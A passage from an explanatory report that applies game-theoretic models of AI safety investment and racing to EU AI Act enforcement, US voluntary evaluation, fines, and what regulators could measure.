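Without a rule, the generalist invests in safety because it can't count on the specialist to make up the difference. Once the specialist has to meet a minimum of 0.40, the generalist can count on that and stops spending on safety. The specialist does just enough to comply, and the product ends up less safe than it was without regulation.

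In this example, every minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 backfires. A lower minimum has no effect, because the generalist would give up more revenue than it saves. If the specialist keeps 80% of the revenue, the range narrows to 0.45 to 0.50.

The last row shows the opposite effect. Both companies would earn more if each invested 0.50, but a promise to do so isn't enough, because the specialist would gain by cutting its investment once the generalist had invested. A rule that binds both companies makes the promise believable. In a fuller version of the model, companies invest in performance as well as safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that at least one weak rule for specialists backfires whenever costs are quadratic and both companies would invest in both safety and performance without regulation. A rule for the generalist alone never backfires.

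The model leaves out rivalry between generalists, enforcement failures and the possibility that a specialist makes the product less safe, which can happen when companies retrain an AI model. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer stresses that the game model doesn't measure any existing law. Still, the game model shows a gap in the usual definition of compliance. At a minimum of 0.40, an inspector would find every specialist compliant and might report success, even though the products had become more dangerous.

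### Enforcement in the European Union

The European Union now has an institution much like the external regulator in the game models. Providers of general-purpose AI have had legal duties since August 2025, such as documenting their models and summarising the training content. The European Commission gained the power to fine them a year later, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). According to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), the maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, and the Commission can also evaluate models and restrict access to them.

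The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. One set of requests covered security, external evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training content or joined informal talks with the AI Office.

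The Commission was still reviewing replies in October, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), which adds that a request is neither proof of a violation nor a sanction. Arab 48 says the 30 companies' replies concerned safety and security, so the accounts differ on what the companies had to explain. None of these accounts, the latest from early December 2026, mentions a fine on a general-purpose provider.

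The AI Office's requests give a first hint of how companies behave when a duty carries no penalty. After a year, more than 30 companies hadn't published the summaries. Some of them may not have broken the rule, because models already on the market in August 2025 have a transition period. Calculating a compliance rate would also require the total number of providers. An early test of whether the threat of penalties is credible would be to count how many companies publish now that the AI Office has asked.

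In the game models, a rival or an inspector discovers the violation, whereas the AI Office starts with what developers tell it and can evaluate an AI model itself if their answers are insufficient. Providers of the AI models with the most widespread risks must also report serious incidents. The Institute for Law & AI notes that OpenAI itself reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office.

A developer that weighs only penalties will report a violation if the penalty for a reported violation is smaller than the penalty for a concealed one multiplied by the chance of discovery. If the regulator would discover one in five concealed violations, the penalty after a report must be less than a fifth of the penalty for concealment. A regulator that relies on reports therefore needs both leniency for developers that report and some ability to find violations on its own.

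A voluntary code of practice helps providers show that they meet the law. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed it. The code resembles the safety pledge of Han and colleagues, but companies that refuse to sign it are still subject to the law and its sanctions. This protects the public better than the pledge model does, but it lacks that model's safeguard against over-regulation.

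The race models also assume that everyone knows what SAFE means from the first round. In July 2026 the EU postponed its requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or medical devices, to December 2027 and August 2028. Legal 500 attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. For now, the EU regulates general-purpose providers more fully than many of the specialists who build on their models. In Laufer and colleagues' model, a rule for the generalist alone can't backfire, but the later rules for specialists could if they are weak and the generalist's duties don't cover the same hazards.

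The newest EU rule, a ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images, took effect on 2 December 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. National authorities and the AI Office enforce the ban, but individuals and organisations can also complain or go to court. Victims can often see these violations themselves, so they are much easier to detect than a skipped safety test inside a company.

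### Voluntary evaluation in the United States

The United States relies more on cooperation at the federal level. A June 2026 executive order created a voluntary framework for leading AI companies to share models with federal evaluators, according to the Hoover Institution (2026). State legislatures introduced about 370 AI measures that year, while the administration sought to override state regulation with a uniform national approach.

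| Arrangement | Who can sanction | Who detects violations | Nearest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose AI | The Commission | Developers through their answers and reports; the AI Office through evaluations | A regulator that chooses whether to enforce |
| EU code of practice | The Commission, under the law behind the code | As above | The safety pledge, except that refusers remain liable |
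| EU ban on intimate images | National authorities, the AI Office and courts | Authorities and people who complain | An external regulator helped by the public |
| US federal framework | Nobody, if participation is voluntary | Federal evaluators, for models that companies share | Ethics guidelines without enforcement |

None of the four is a market of licensed auditors who lose their pay when they miss a violation. The AI Office has asked providers about external evaluations, but evaluators paid by the developer lack the incentive that makes vigilant pay effective.

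A voluntary framework can still improve detection, but detection changes a violator's payoff only if evaluators publish their findings or a penalty follows. Publication might lead customers to avoid an unsafe product, much as they do in the models with conditional users.

The US government can also act much more forcefully. In June 2026 it required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest models, citing national security and cybersecurity. Laufer writes in Fast Company Middle East that Anthropic couldn't verify users' nationality in real time and temporarily withdrew the models for everyone. This resembles a speed penalty, though the government wasn't punishing a proven safety violation. A few weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a new model and published its weights, the files needed to run it. Unlike the institution in the race models, which slows every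 violator, a national government may slow only the companies under its authority.

### Fines in place of lost speed

The race models need a way to translate the EU's fines into lost speed. Suppose that a regulator always takes a share f of everything a violator wins, without changing who wins. In a race for a large prize, this has the same effect on the imitation threshold as cutting s to (1 − f)s. The threshold becomes

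p_r > 1 − 1/[3(1 − f)s]

At s = 1.5, a fine of 3% of the winnings lowers the risk threshold above which imitation favours SAFE from 0.778 to 0.771. The fine would have to take two thirds of the winnings to make imitation favour SAFE throughout the dilemma zone. Restricting market access is therefore the much stronger sanction in this setting, because it can deprive a violator of the prize.

The comparison values the prize at turnover in the year that the fine covers. A lasting monopoly would be worth many years of turnover, so the fine would be an even smaller share of it. But 3% of turnover can be a large part of a company's profit, and it may be enough to deter a violation that only saves money.

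The model of Alalawi and colleagues describes that case. If the regulator catches and fines 20% of violators, a fine of 3% of turnover deters companies from skipping precautions that cost less than 0.6% of turnover. Such a fine could make a company write a training summary, but might not stop it from rushing an unsafe model to market to win a race.

### What could be measured

The maximum penalty is the easiest number in these models to find, because it is written in the law. Developers also need to know how large a typical penalty is and how often a violation leads to one, which requires a record of decided cases.

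Bova and colleagues suggest estimating the detection rate from how reliable current audits of advanced AI are across related sectors, but they doubt whether governments would learn the answer early enough to change course. Counting the violations that auditors find isn't enough, because nobody knows how many they miss. A regulator could estimate the rate directly by planting known flaws in test systems and recording how many the auditors find, though auditors might do worse on kinds of flaws that nobody thought to plant.

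Companies could record how long safety tests and safeguards delay each release. These records would help to estimate the speed advantage, s, but s compares a careful developer with one that skips every precaution, and few companies are likely to match either description. Cimpeanu and colleagues vary s from 1 to 5, which moves the risk at which SAFE becomes jointly better from 0 to 0.8.

There is no agreed estimate of the disaster risk, the value of the prize or the harm to outsiders. Past incidents are little help in estimating the chance that a future system will ruin its developer. Rough measurements of how much faster developers move when they skip precautions could still be useful. At a disaster risk of 10%, developers jointly earn more from SAFE if the speed gain is below 11%, and more from UNSAFE if it is above that.
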